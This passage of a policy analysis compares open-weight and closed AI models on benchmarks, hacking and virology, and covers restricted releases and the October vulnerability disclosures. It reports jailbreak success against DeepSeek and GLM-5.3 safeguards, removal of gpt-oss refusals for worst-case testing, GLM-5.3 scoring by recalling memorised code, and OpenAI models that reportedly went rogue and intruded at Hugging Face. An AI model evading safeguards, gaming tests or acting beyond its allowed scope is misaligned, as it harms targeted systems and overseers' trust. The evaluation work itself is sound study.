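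On FrontierMath, a set of unpublished and very difficult mathematics problems, the lag seems to have stayed at seven months or more. Aigazine, a news site, reported in early 2026 that Chinese open-weight models were about seven months behind on the three easier tiers, based on Epoch AI's results. In July, scaling01 found from Epoch AI's first results for Kimi K3 that it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which had come out 217 days earlier. OpenAI's access to the problems is a particular concern here because GPT-5.2 Pro is an OpenAI model.

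Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 test physical assembly and design, which developers have probably had little reason to train for. In *AssemblyWorld* (2026), models put together IKEA furniture, industrial objects and broken objects in a 3D simulation. GPT-6 Astra did best of eight systems, and the stronger closed models were far ahead of the open-weight ones. In *LMBuild* (2026), models design structures that have to stand up and work. Closed models averaged 63.4 points and open-weight models 33.9, and the scores barely changed when the researchers used only a quarter of the objects. Neither result can be converted into a lag in months, because no one has run a long series of older models on these tests. The LMBuild averages also depend on which models the researchers picked, so they don't compare the best closed model with the best open-weight one.

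### What the US government has found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American counterpart of AISI and belongs to the Department of Commerce. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate frontier models from China.

CAISI published its first such evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI did not estimate the gap in months.

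The same evaluation used a common jailbreaking technique to try to get round the models' refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests made this way, compared with 8% for the American models. Users of V3.1 or its relatives therefore hardly needed to retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released on 6 November. CAISI rated it the most capable Chinese model so far but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI again didn't estimate the lag in months, but its published scores show how much the lag varied by subject. On one mathematics competition, Kimi K2 Thinking got 93.1% and GPT-5, then three months old, got 91.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, Kimi got 56.2% and Claude Opus 4 got 66.7%. Opus 4 had come out five and a half months before Kimi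 K2 Thinking, so Kimi was at least that far behind on that test. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Kimi got 40.0%, the same as V3.1, while GPT-5 got 73.5%.

The third evaluation, from 1 May 2026, gives a lag. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, after testing it on nine benchmarks in five domains. These are the scores, with those of two American models:

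| Benchmark | Domain | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (private) | software | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-bench Verified | software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | natural sciences | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond | natural sciences | 90% | 91% | 96% |
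| OTIS-AIME 2025 | mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

CAISI combined the scores using a simpler variant of the method behind the ECI. It estimates a difficulty for each question instead of each benchmark, and assumes that the chance of success rises equally steeply with ability on every question. On the resulting scale, V4 Pro has 800 points, Opus 4.6 has 999, and GPT-5.5, which came out one day before V4 Pro, has 1,260. An extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. On a task that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have about a 75% chance and GPT-5.5 about a 93% chance.

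Almost all of the lag comes from three tests: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. On the other six, V4 Pro averages 87.8% and Opus 4.6 averages 87.2%. DeepSeek's report didn't include the three tests, which explains why it could place V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old, while CAISI matched it with GPT-5 from August 2025.

Some of the six easy comparisons barely distinguish recent models, because nearly all of them score above 90%. But models still have room to improve on FrontierScience, where V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6. The benchmark covers physics, chemistry and biology, so it is the closest thing in CAISI's set to a biology test. The overall lag of eight months therefore may not apply to science.

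### Objections to CAISI's figure

Outsiders can't check results from a private test. PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language, is CAISI's own benchmark, and CAISI had not yet published a detailed description of it. This objection has some force, because the private tests account for much of the measured gap. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by about five points on a plain average of all nine benchmarks, but by only one and a half points without PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

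Publishing the tests would ruin them, however, and one of the two, ARC-AGI-2, can be checked against scores published by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. According to a comment under *How far behind are open models?*, the foundation scored Opus 4.6 at about 69% and GPT-5.5 at 85%. CAISI, which averages the puzzles differently, gave them lower scores of 63% and 79%, which suggests that it wasn't trying to flatter American models.

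The weighting is a less obvious weakness. CAISI weights domains equally, and weights benchmarks equally within each domain. If these weights apply to the nine tests that V4 Pro took, one hacking test and one set of puzzles each count for a fifth of the total, while each mathematics competition counts for a fifteenth. Half the weight then falls on the three tests where V4 Pro did badly. Weighting domains equally is defensible, but so is weighting all benchmarks equally, which would shrink the gap. V4 Pro is still behind Opus 4.6 on a simple average under either weighting, and Opus 4.6 came out 78 days earlier, so about two and a half months is a rough minimum for the gap on these nine tests.

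The choice of comparison models could also bias the result. In September 2025, CAISI tested only DeepSeek, so its finding did not necessarily apply to Chinese models in general. Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model two months later, was only modestly better, which suggests that this made little difference. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's lag from 35 models, so the estimate did not depend on any single one. The cost comparison, however, used only GPT-5.4 mini, because no other American model was both good enough and cheap enough. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

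CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which has an obvious interest in finding that American models lead. When the first evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. His press release is a good reason to read the results instead of the summary. But several steps in the later evaluation suggest that CAISI was not trying to make DeepSeek look bad. It hosted V4 Pro itself on cloud servers, used the settings that DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond score to check that the model was working properly. By its own account, it chose the benchmarks before it had the results. It also published the finding that V4 Pro was good value, after finding the opposite for earlier DeepSeek models.

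CAISI hosted the model itself, so its result also helps address the hosting problem in the LessWrong study. If faulty hosts were the main reason for long lags on private tests, the lag should have shrunk when CAISI avoided them, but it was still about eight months. This doesn't fully rule out hosting errors, because an error could affect long tasks without affecting short exam questions like GPQA's.

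The objection that holds up best is that CAISI tested every model in the same simple harness, the program that lets a model run commands and see the results. Developers increasingly train models to work with their own harnesses, so a model may perform below its ability in a shared one. A shared harness is fair for comparing models, but someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can pair it with whichever harness works best.

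### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind, or eight

V4 Pro is the best case for finding out why estimates disagree, because four groups placed the same model, released on 24 April 2026, among closed ones:

| Who compared it | Tests | Closest closed models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | benchmarks of its own choice | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 to 2.6 |
| Bulatov | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
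| AISI | 70 narrow hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 | 5.0 to 8.5 |
| CAISI | nine benchmarks in five domains | GPT-5 | about 8 |

AISI's result, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, shows how much the estimated lag can depend on the counting rule. V4 Pro did better than GPT-5 and worse than Opus 4.5. It was 5.0 months behind if one counts from Opus 4.5, the first closed model to do at least as well, and 8.5 months behind if one counts from GPT-5. The British "five months" and the American "eight months" could therefore describe much the same performance.

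Bulatov's figure and the five-month figure both measure the lag from the first closed model that did at least as well, so the difference of nearly three months between them must come from the tests. Whether the counting rule explains the other three and a half months depends on whether V4 Pro was slightly better or slightly worse than GPT-5. CAISI wrote only that the two perform similarly. If V4 Pro was slightly better, Bulatov's rule would start from a later closed model and give a shorter lag, perhaps five months. If it was slightly worse, Bulatov's rule would also start from GPT-5, and the whole difference between two months and eight would come from the tests.

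Other comparisons suggest that the choice of tests usually matters more than the counting rule. The LessWrong study applied the same rule to both kinds of benchmark and found a lag about four months longer on private ones than on public ones. Epoch AI changed only the standard for catching up, on the same data, and its average lag rose from four months to six. The choice of tests therefore seems to change the measured lag by three or four months, and the counting rule by one or two. The rule matters more when the closed models scoring just above and just below the open-weight one were released far apart, as GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were.

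The counting rule can produce two correct delays from one score, and the LessWrong study would count both. Commenters on the study worked out that if V4 Pro scored 40% to 52% on ARC-AGI-2, the score would add one delay of about five months, for levels that closed models first reached in November 2025, and a separate delay of eight or nine months, for a lower level they reached earlier.

### Kimi K3 on its own tests and on other people's

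When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, many people thought the lag had disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that American AI leaders and policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that the lag was six to twelve months. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three closed models had been released within the previous 49 days.

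scaling01 objects to the selection. Of the 35 benchmarks, 24 test vision or agentic tasks and eight test coding. None tests hacking, biology, chemistry or long documents, and there is hardly any difficult mathematics. The results support the view that Kimi K3 codes about as well as the best closed models, but not that it is as good overall.

Moonshot's own harness also helped its model's score. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer's command line, Moonshot reported 88.3 with that harness. The evaluation company Vals AI measured 80.9 with the harness it uses for every model, according to *Hidden Capabilities Revealed* (2026), an analysis by the investment firm Gradient. Moonshot gave the closed models the same advantage by testing them in their own developers' harnesses.

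Vals AI's results suggest that open-weight models can do well on private questions. Most of its tests use private questions, and Kimi K3 scored 74.7% on its overall index, almost level with Claude Opus 5 (74.8%) and Fable 5 (75.1%). Kimi K3 was also within 0.2 points of Fable 5 on extracting facts from 200-page credit agreements. However, it scored 44.2% on legal research, compared with 55.3% for Opus 5. It ranked 18th of 76 models on medical coding (assigning billing codes to patient records) and 33rd of 90 on mortgage tax.

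Gradient concludes that open-weight models have caught up where a computer can check the answer but remain behind where the work needs expert judgement. It attributes the remaining gap to the billions of dollars that closed developers spend on expert reasoning from doctors, lawyers and others. Gradient invests in companies that would benefit if this were true, but the scores fit the pattern. Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge fits it too, with Kimi K3 answering 70.1% of software engineering questions correctly but only 37.5% of health questions. If the pattern holds, part of the longer lag on private benchmarks comes from their subjects, not their secrecy. Advice on a failing laboratory procedure is probably closer to expert work than to coding.

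In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), government testers found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models at hacking, though ahead of the previous best open-weight model. Because the model was brittle, Clark, who co-founded Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to benchmarks in a way that somewhat reduced its general ability.

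scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's lag on two indices with the same rules, which gives the cleanest separation of tests from counting:

| Way of counting | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | ECI (preliminary) |
|---|---|---|
| From the closed models just above and just below | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Between smooth trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |

Changing the index shifts the lag by more than three months in either row, compared with one or two months for changing the rule. All four figures measure the lag up to the announcement on 16 July. Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July, so the lag for a downloadable model was a little longer.

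### Growing or shrinking

The LessWrong study found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since. The study's private and public benchmarks share no tests and both show this trend, so it is less likely to be due to chance. CAISI's reports are only loosely consistent with the trend. CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4 Pro is much longer than most estimates for R1, but CAISI describes eight months as the usual American lead, not as an increase.

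Other series suggest that the gap is narrowing. Bulatov's estimates of the lag fell from nearly ten months to between two and three and a half months, although the high initial figure is doubtful. SemiAnalysis finds that open-weight models catch up faster in each era. scaling01 extended the trend lines on the Intelligence Index and found that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027. The same exercise on the ECI gives no date because the lines don't meet.

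Coding seems to be the main reason for the disagreement. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* calculated the lag separately for 18 datasets from Artificial Analysis. The average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while in most other datasets it grew moderately. An index that gives coding a lot of weight will therefore show the lag shrinking. By scaling01's count, agentic and short coding tasks make up 58% of the Intelligence Index. The forecast in Doubleword's title did not come true, as the best open-weight model was still about three months behind on 3 December.

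Whether the lag appears to be growing also depends on the starting date. The lag was smallest in January 2025, so almost any later figure looks like growth by comparison. It has clearly shrunk since 2023, when open-weight models needed more than a year to match GPT-4. The LessWrong study also ended before Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, and one of its authors had expected V4 Pro to shorten the gap more than it did. Open-weight developers appear to have nearly caught up in coding but not to have gained ground in most other areas since early 2025.

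All these trends compare an open-weight model with earlier closed models it has already matched, but a government that has just restricted a closed model needs a forecast of when an open-weight model will match it. scaling01 made one for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. On the ECI trend, Chinese models would reach its level in March 2027, after 11 months. Moonshot's steeper trend gave late December 2026, with a range from 7 November to 22 February 2027. Moonshot may have reached that level just before this range. On 4 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. If Fable 5.1 is at least as good as Mythos Preview, the wait was about seven months on that index. Kimi K3 was further behind on the ECI than on the Progress Index, so the wait on the ECI may well be longer.

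## The lag on hacking tests, and what a head start was used for

Models could also do serious harm by helping people hack, and researchers have measured the lag more thoroughly for hacking than for biology, partly because a computer can mark the results. An attack on a test machine either works or fails, so testers can give the same tasks to many models without paying an expert to judge every answer.

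Hacking is also the only field where most of the delay gained by restricting access to a model has already passed. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to vetted defenders because of its hacking skills. Less than five months later, Z.ai published the weights of a model that came close to it. What defenders did in those months is the best evidence so far of how much time to prepare helps.

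### How many months behind

For its July 2026 study, AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks that required skills such as breaking weak cryptography or finding a way into a website. A data analyst with little knowledge of security could do the 18 easiest, while the eight hardest would normally need someone with at least ten years' experience. AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

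| Open-weight model | Test | Closed models at a similar level | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | simulated network | none (worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 7 or more |

AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. The lag clearly narrowed on the short tasks, but it is doubtful that it did on the simulated network. V4 Pro did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models at hacking even when it came out, so V4 Pro's lag on the network was probably longer than AISI's overall range.

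AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or just loses track of a long task. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. The network is still the more relevant test for real attacks, since breaking into a company takes many steps in a row, but it lacks the defenders and alarms that real companies have.

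Open-weight models make up for some of the lag by being cheap. At list prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although repeated attempts don't help with a step the model can't do at all.

All the closed models in the table came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI warned that its results didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. The difference was already large on The Last Ones. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in six of ten attempts.

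The newer closed models were far ahead in the joint test of Kimi K3 that UK AISI and CAISI published on 23 July. The test used ExploitBench, a public benchmark that gives a model a known vulnerability (a software flaw an attacker could use) and asks for an exploit, a working attack on that flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models gained full control of the target on 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on none.

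This score gap is compatible with a lag of only a few months. GLM-5.2 was about as good as the best closed models of February, but the closed models of April were much better.

Epoch AI has a more recent estimate, from a version of its capabilities index that uses only cybersecurity tests. In October 2026, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on this index. That was above GPT-5.4 from March (157) and below GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165), both from April, so Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months. The best closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

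AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the US government estimates the same model's lag at about four months. Most of the difference probably comes from the dates used. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, GPT-5.5 was four months old and Mythos Preview nearly five. By late October, those two models were six months old or slightly more, and nobody had published a better open-weight model for hacking.

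Neither estimate follows from the general lag. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that the model trails closed models by six months in overall ability but by only four months in hacking. Epoch AI's figures instead show a longer lag on hacking than on its general index. The two sources cover different dates and models, but they show that the lag on hacking can be shorter or longer than the general lag.

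### Anthropic keeps Mythos Preview for defenders

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The company gave trusted organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool.

Anthropic's Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain the decision in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. The model was good at finding complicated vulnerabilities, but they worried more that it could turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and combine several into a complete attack. A list of flaws is of limited use to someone who can't do that work, and a model that does it for them removes the need for much of the expertise.

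Defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, by Anthropic's count. Mozilla reported that Mythos Preview had found 271 in its Firefox browser alone, according to Leodex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*. Each flaw found still needed a patch (an update that removes the flaw), and each patch had to reach the people running the software.

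Some people doubted that the restriction was necessary. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Mythos Preview. If the sceptics are right, Anthropic was the only company with this ability for just a short time. But GPT-5.5 is also a closed model, so its release didn't end the preparation window.

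A different criticism is that Anthropic focused on the wrong threshold. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single difficult task limits most of the criminal hacking economy. On this view, criminals could gain more from an assistant that helps with many ordinary tasks and runs on private machines than from the most skilled model. A serious part of the danger would then have arrived with GLM-5.2 in June, two months before GLM-5.3, and keeping the most skilled model away from criminals would have done nothing to reduce it.

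GLM-5.2 was also useful to defenders. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, used it to contain an intrusion by OpenAI models that had gone rogue (Shen, 2026, *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*).

### Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) attributes this to Z.ai deliberately training the model on hacking tasks in controlled environments. The company held the weights back for two weeks of safety work and gave selected security partners access first. It then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

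This was a short version of what Anthropic had done, but Z.ai presented it as a challenge to restricted access. Z.ai argued that open-source maintainers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. The argument has some merit, because volunteers maintain a lot of the software that the internet depends on, and a programme for vetted users will always reach large organisations more easily than volunteers.

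GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, yet Epoch AI ranked it first among open-weight models for hacking. Specialised training apparently mattered more for this skill than size. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up about 160 gigabytes and fits on a single rented server.

How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview depends on the test. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities, it scored 84.5%, higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that it did less well on other security and coding benchmarks. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. On that evidence, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in late September, in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*,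 that models as capable as Mythos Preview had reached the public. They work for Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that its April warning was justified. CAISI's assessment, published twelve days earlier, also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

The security company Irregular found a wider gap on long attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Irregular had first seen progress comparable to GLM-5.3's in GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which suggests a lag of about eight months on this kind of attack.

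Memorised training data also affects hacking tests that use open-source code, because a model may remember the correct version and spot the flaw by comparison. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also use remembered code, so it doesn't necessarily shorten the measured lag.

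On safeguards, Anthropic found that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's protections and failed against its own safeguarded models.

If GLM-5.3 counts as a match for Mythos Preview, the preparation window lasted 143 days, a little under five months. If a match requires an equal score on Epoch AI's cyber index, the window was still open in late October, after six and a half months.

### The disclosures of October

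Over a few days in the third week of October, developers and security companies disclosed an unusually large number of severe vulnerabilities. People began to call the month "Black October".

The best-known case was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, describes how security teams at Calif and Wiz found the flaws independently, both using closed models. Calif was working in an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. An audit had found one of the flaws in 2024, but PHP's developers left it alone because they had bigger concerns, couldn't agree on a fix, and didn't think anyone could turn it into a working attack, an assumption that AI models made unsafe.

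Details of the flaws leaked before the patch was ready, and the developers released it a day early, on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to use the flaws to 17 October and the start of mass attacks to shortly after the patch came out. *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (Dowling, 2026) reports that 32 British government services went offline, mostly because their operators took them down as a precaution while installing the update.

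In October, GitLab, a platform on which companies store and manage their code, patched its second maximum-severity flaw of the month. Customers who had installed the fixes of 12 October had to update again (eSecurity Planet, *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update*, 2026). The flaw had been in the software since 2014. Customers have little time to install such fixes. In September, attackers began exploiting another GitLab flaw one day after its disclosure (Arghire, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*, 2026).

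In the PHP case, defenders with early access to closed models found old flaws and reported them. The trouble came from the leak and from the time everyone else needed to update, which suggests that the events of October were not damage done by GLM-5.3 after its release. We would also expect a burst of disclosures if defenders were making good use of their head start.

### What defenders had not fixed

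Many software vulnerabilities remained open when GLM-5.3's weights came out. Z.ai's tests with the model found 2,436 in 269 software projects, including 1,097 rated medium or high severity. Some were about 40 years old. Glasswing's defenders may already have reported some of the 2,436, but the total suggests that four months of searching had not found every vulnerability.

Defenders also had trouble getting finished patches to users. Chmura predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase within months. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP when PHP2Shell became public. A company that runs GitLab on its own machines has to install each update itself, while GitLab can update its hosted service for every customer at once.

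Even well-run software projects publish a fix in their source code before they deliver the update, and in the meantime anyone can read the fix and work out which flaw it removes. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to build attacks. The model produced a working attack on each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took twelve hours.

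The experiment cost more than those figures suggest. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. They spent about the same on Google's Chrome browser and didn't break into it. But an attacker with a working setup could reuse it for every new version.

Mozilla had already searched Firefox for flaws with Mythos Preview, but Ament and colleagues could still break into every version they tried. Their attacks on the most recent versions also needed a flaw that nobody had published. Either Mozilla's search had missed it or it had entered the code since. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, after the researchers reported it. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but Ament and colleagues think even this may be too slow.

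### Whether anyone has traced harm to open-weight models

So far, nobody appears to have publicly traced a serious attack to GLM-5.3 or any other open-weight model. In early autumn, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, little seemed to have changed. Lambert argued from this that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview itself had been open-weight in April. Lambert thought there would have been more incidents, but that they would have sped up an existing trend rather than started a new kind of danger.

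In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written in October, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it, and no longer thinks "fine" is the right word for a period of expensive and disruptive repairs. Lambert also stresses that an exploit is only one part of an attack. A criminal using the Firefox exploit, for instance, would still have to get victims to visit a particular website. Billions were suspected stolen from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that week, but Lambert considers the cryptocurrency industry a poor indicator because it has always had large hacks.

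Lambert is right that the worst predictions haven't come true. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin said the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. But the calm after August is poor evidence about what would have happened if they had had it in April, because by the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had been searching for flaws with Mythos Preview for almost five months. September would have been quiet whether the head start worked or the danger was exaggerated from the beginning.

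The lack of traced attacks is also weak evidence because attacks that use open-weight models are hard to trace. Anthropic has published reports of criminals and spies misusing its models, but Z.ai can't do the same for private copies of GLM-5.3. An investigator may find the attacker's tools on a victim's network without being able to tell which model wrote them. Open-weight models could therefore have contributed to some of the autumn's attacks without investigators knowing.

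A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping these models from bad actors an unwinnable battle. It argues that governments should concentrate on securing their systems, on the assumption that everyone will eventually have a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. That may be right in the long run, but the months of restriction still have some value, because securing systems takes time and restriction is one way to get it.

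### What carries over to biology

The hacking case shows that a developer can shorten the lag in one field by training for it. According to forecasts based on general indices, no Chinese model would match Mythos Preview before November 2026, but Z.ai came close in hacking in August with a fairly small model. A developer might shorten the lag in biology too by training a model intensively for laboratory work or drug discovery. A government that relied on the general indices would then overestimate how much time it had.

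Some evidence also suggests that the lags on hacking and biology are similar. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the safety organisation SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both kinds of task. But AISI's warning about extending its hacking results to other capabilities still applies, and one evaluation of one model doesn't remove the need to test biology directly.

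The benefit of a head start carries over much less well to biology. In software, the model that finds a flaw gives defenders most of what they need to fix it. They can write a patch within days or weeks, copy it at no cost and send it to hundreds of millions of people. The patch then works against every attacker who tries that flaw, whichever model they use. A model that can help someone make a pathogen more dangerous doesn't also supply a vaccine, and developing, testing and manufacturing one takes far longer than writing a patch.

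Mistakes are also easier to undo in software. British officials could switch off 32 services, install an update and switch them on again, which is impossible with an outbreak. Even with these advantages, five months was too short for defenders to find all the important flaws or get every patch installed.

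## The lag on biology tests

Nobody appears to have published a lag in months calculated from biology tests alone. The closest candidate is in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a post by SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks. The post puts closed models only about four months ahead of open-weight ones. But the paper behind it, *BioTIER* (2026), cites Epoch AI's general estimate, also four months, so SecureBio was probably repeating that figure. SaferAI's finding about GLM-5.2, which The Next Web reported, covers hacking and biology together, and its "a few months" is too vague to calculate with.

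SecureBio could properly estimate the lag using the Bio Capabilities Index on its public dashboard, which it calculates with the same method as the ECI. The announcement of the index does not include a lag between closed and open-weight models. Until someone publishes one, the only option is to estimate it from the scores and release dates of individual models, and those estimates differ a lot from test to test.

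### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), published in April 2025, has 322 questions about problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment failed or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists contributed more than 500 draft questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed the drafts without knowing who had written them, and the organisers removed any that non-experts could answer with a web search. They also left out the most hazardous material. A high score therefore shows that a model is good at ordinary troubleshooting, which helps vaccine researchers as much as someone who means harm.

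In the multiple-choice format, a question lists several statements, and an answer is marked correct only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though they answered only questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the virologists.

eWeek reported that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6%, 5.2 points behind o3, which came out three months later. Taken at face value, the scores also put R1 ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (37.6%), which Google released two months after R1. That would make R1, a downloadable model, the best virology model of any kind until o3 came out.

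R1's and o3's scores probably don't cover the same questions, though. Of the 322 questions, 221 include an image, and R1 can only read text, so it almost certainly answered just the other 101, while o3 answered all of them. If images make questions harder for models, R1 skipped the harder two-thirds of the test, and o3 would have led by more on the questions they both answered. With only 101 questions, R1's score also has a margin of error of nine or ten points either way, nearly twice o3's lead.

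The comparison shows that R1, a downloadable model, was already far ahead of typical virologists on written questions in January 2025. It can't show whether R1 trailed the best closed model, or by how much.

### OpenAI plays the attacker

OpenAI made a more careful comparison before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals and train it further, so the published version's scores may understate what an attacker could get out of it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore removed gpt-oss's refusals and trained it to do as well as possible on biology tasks while using a web browser. They assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars and used OpenAI's best training methods.

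On four SecureBio tests, including the VCT, the altered gpt-oss did about as well on average as o3. It scored three to five points higher than an updated DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025 that could also browse the web. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest.

o3 was 111 days old when gpt-oss came out. On SecureBio's tests, then, it took a little under four months for an open-weight model to match o3, provided that someone put in the work OpenAI did. On OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss had not fully caught up.

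The gap of three to five points between R1 and o3's level is close to April's 5.2, but it is probably overstated. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the Chinese models, which they acknowledge underestimates what an attacker could do with them. Without the retraining and the browser, gpt-oss had no clear lead over other open-weight models. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored as high or nearly as high.

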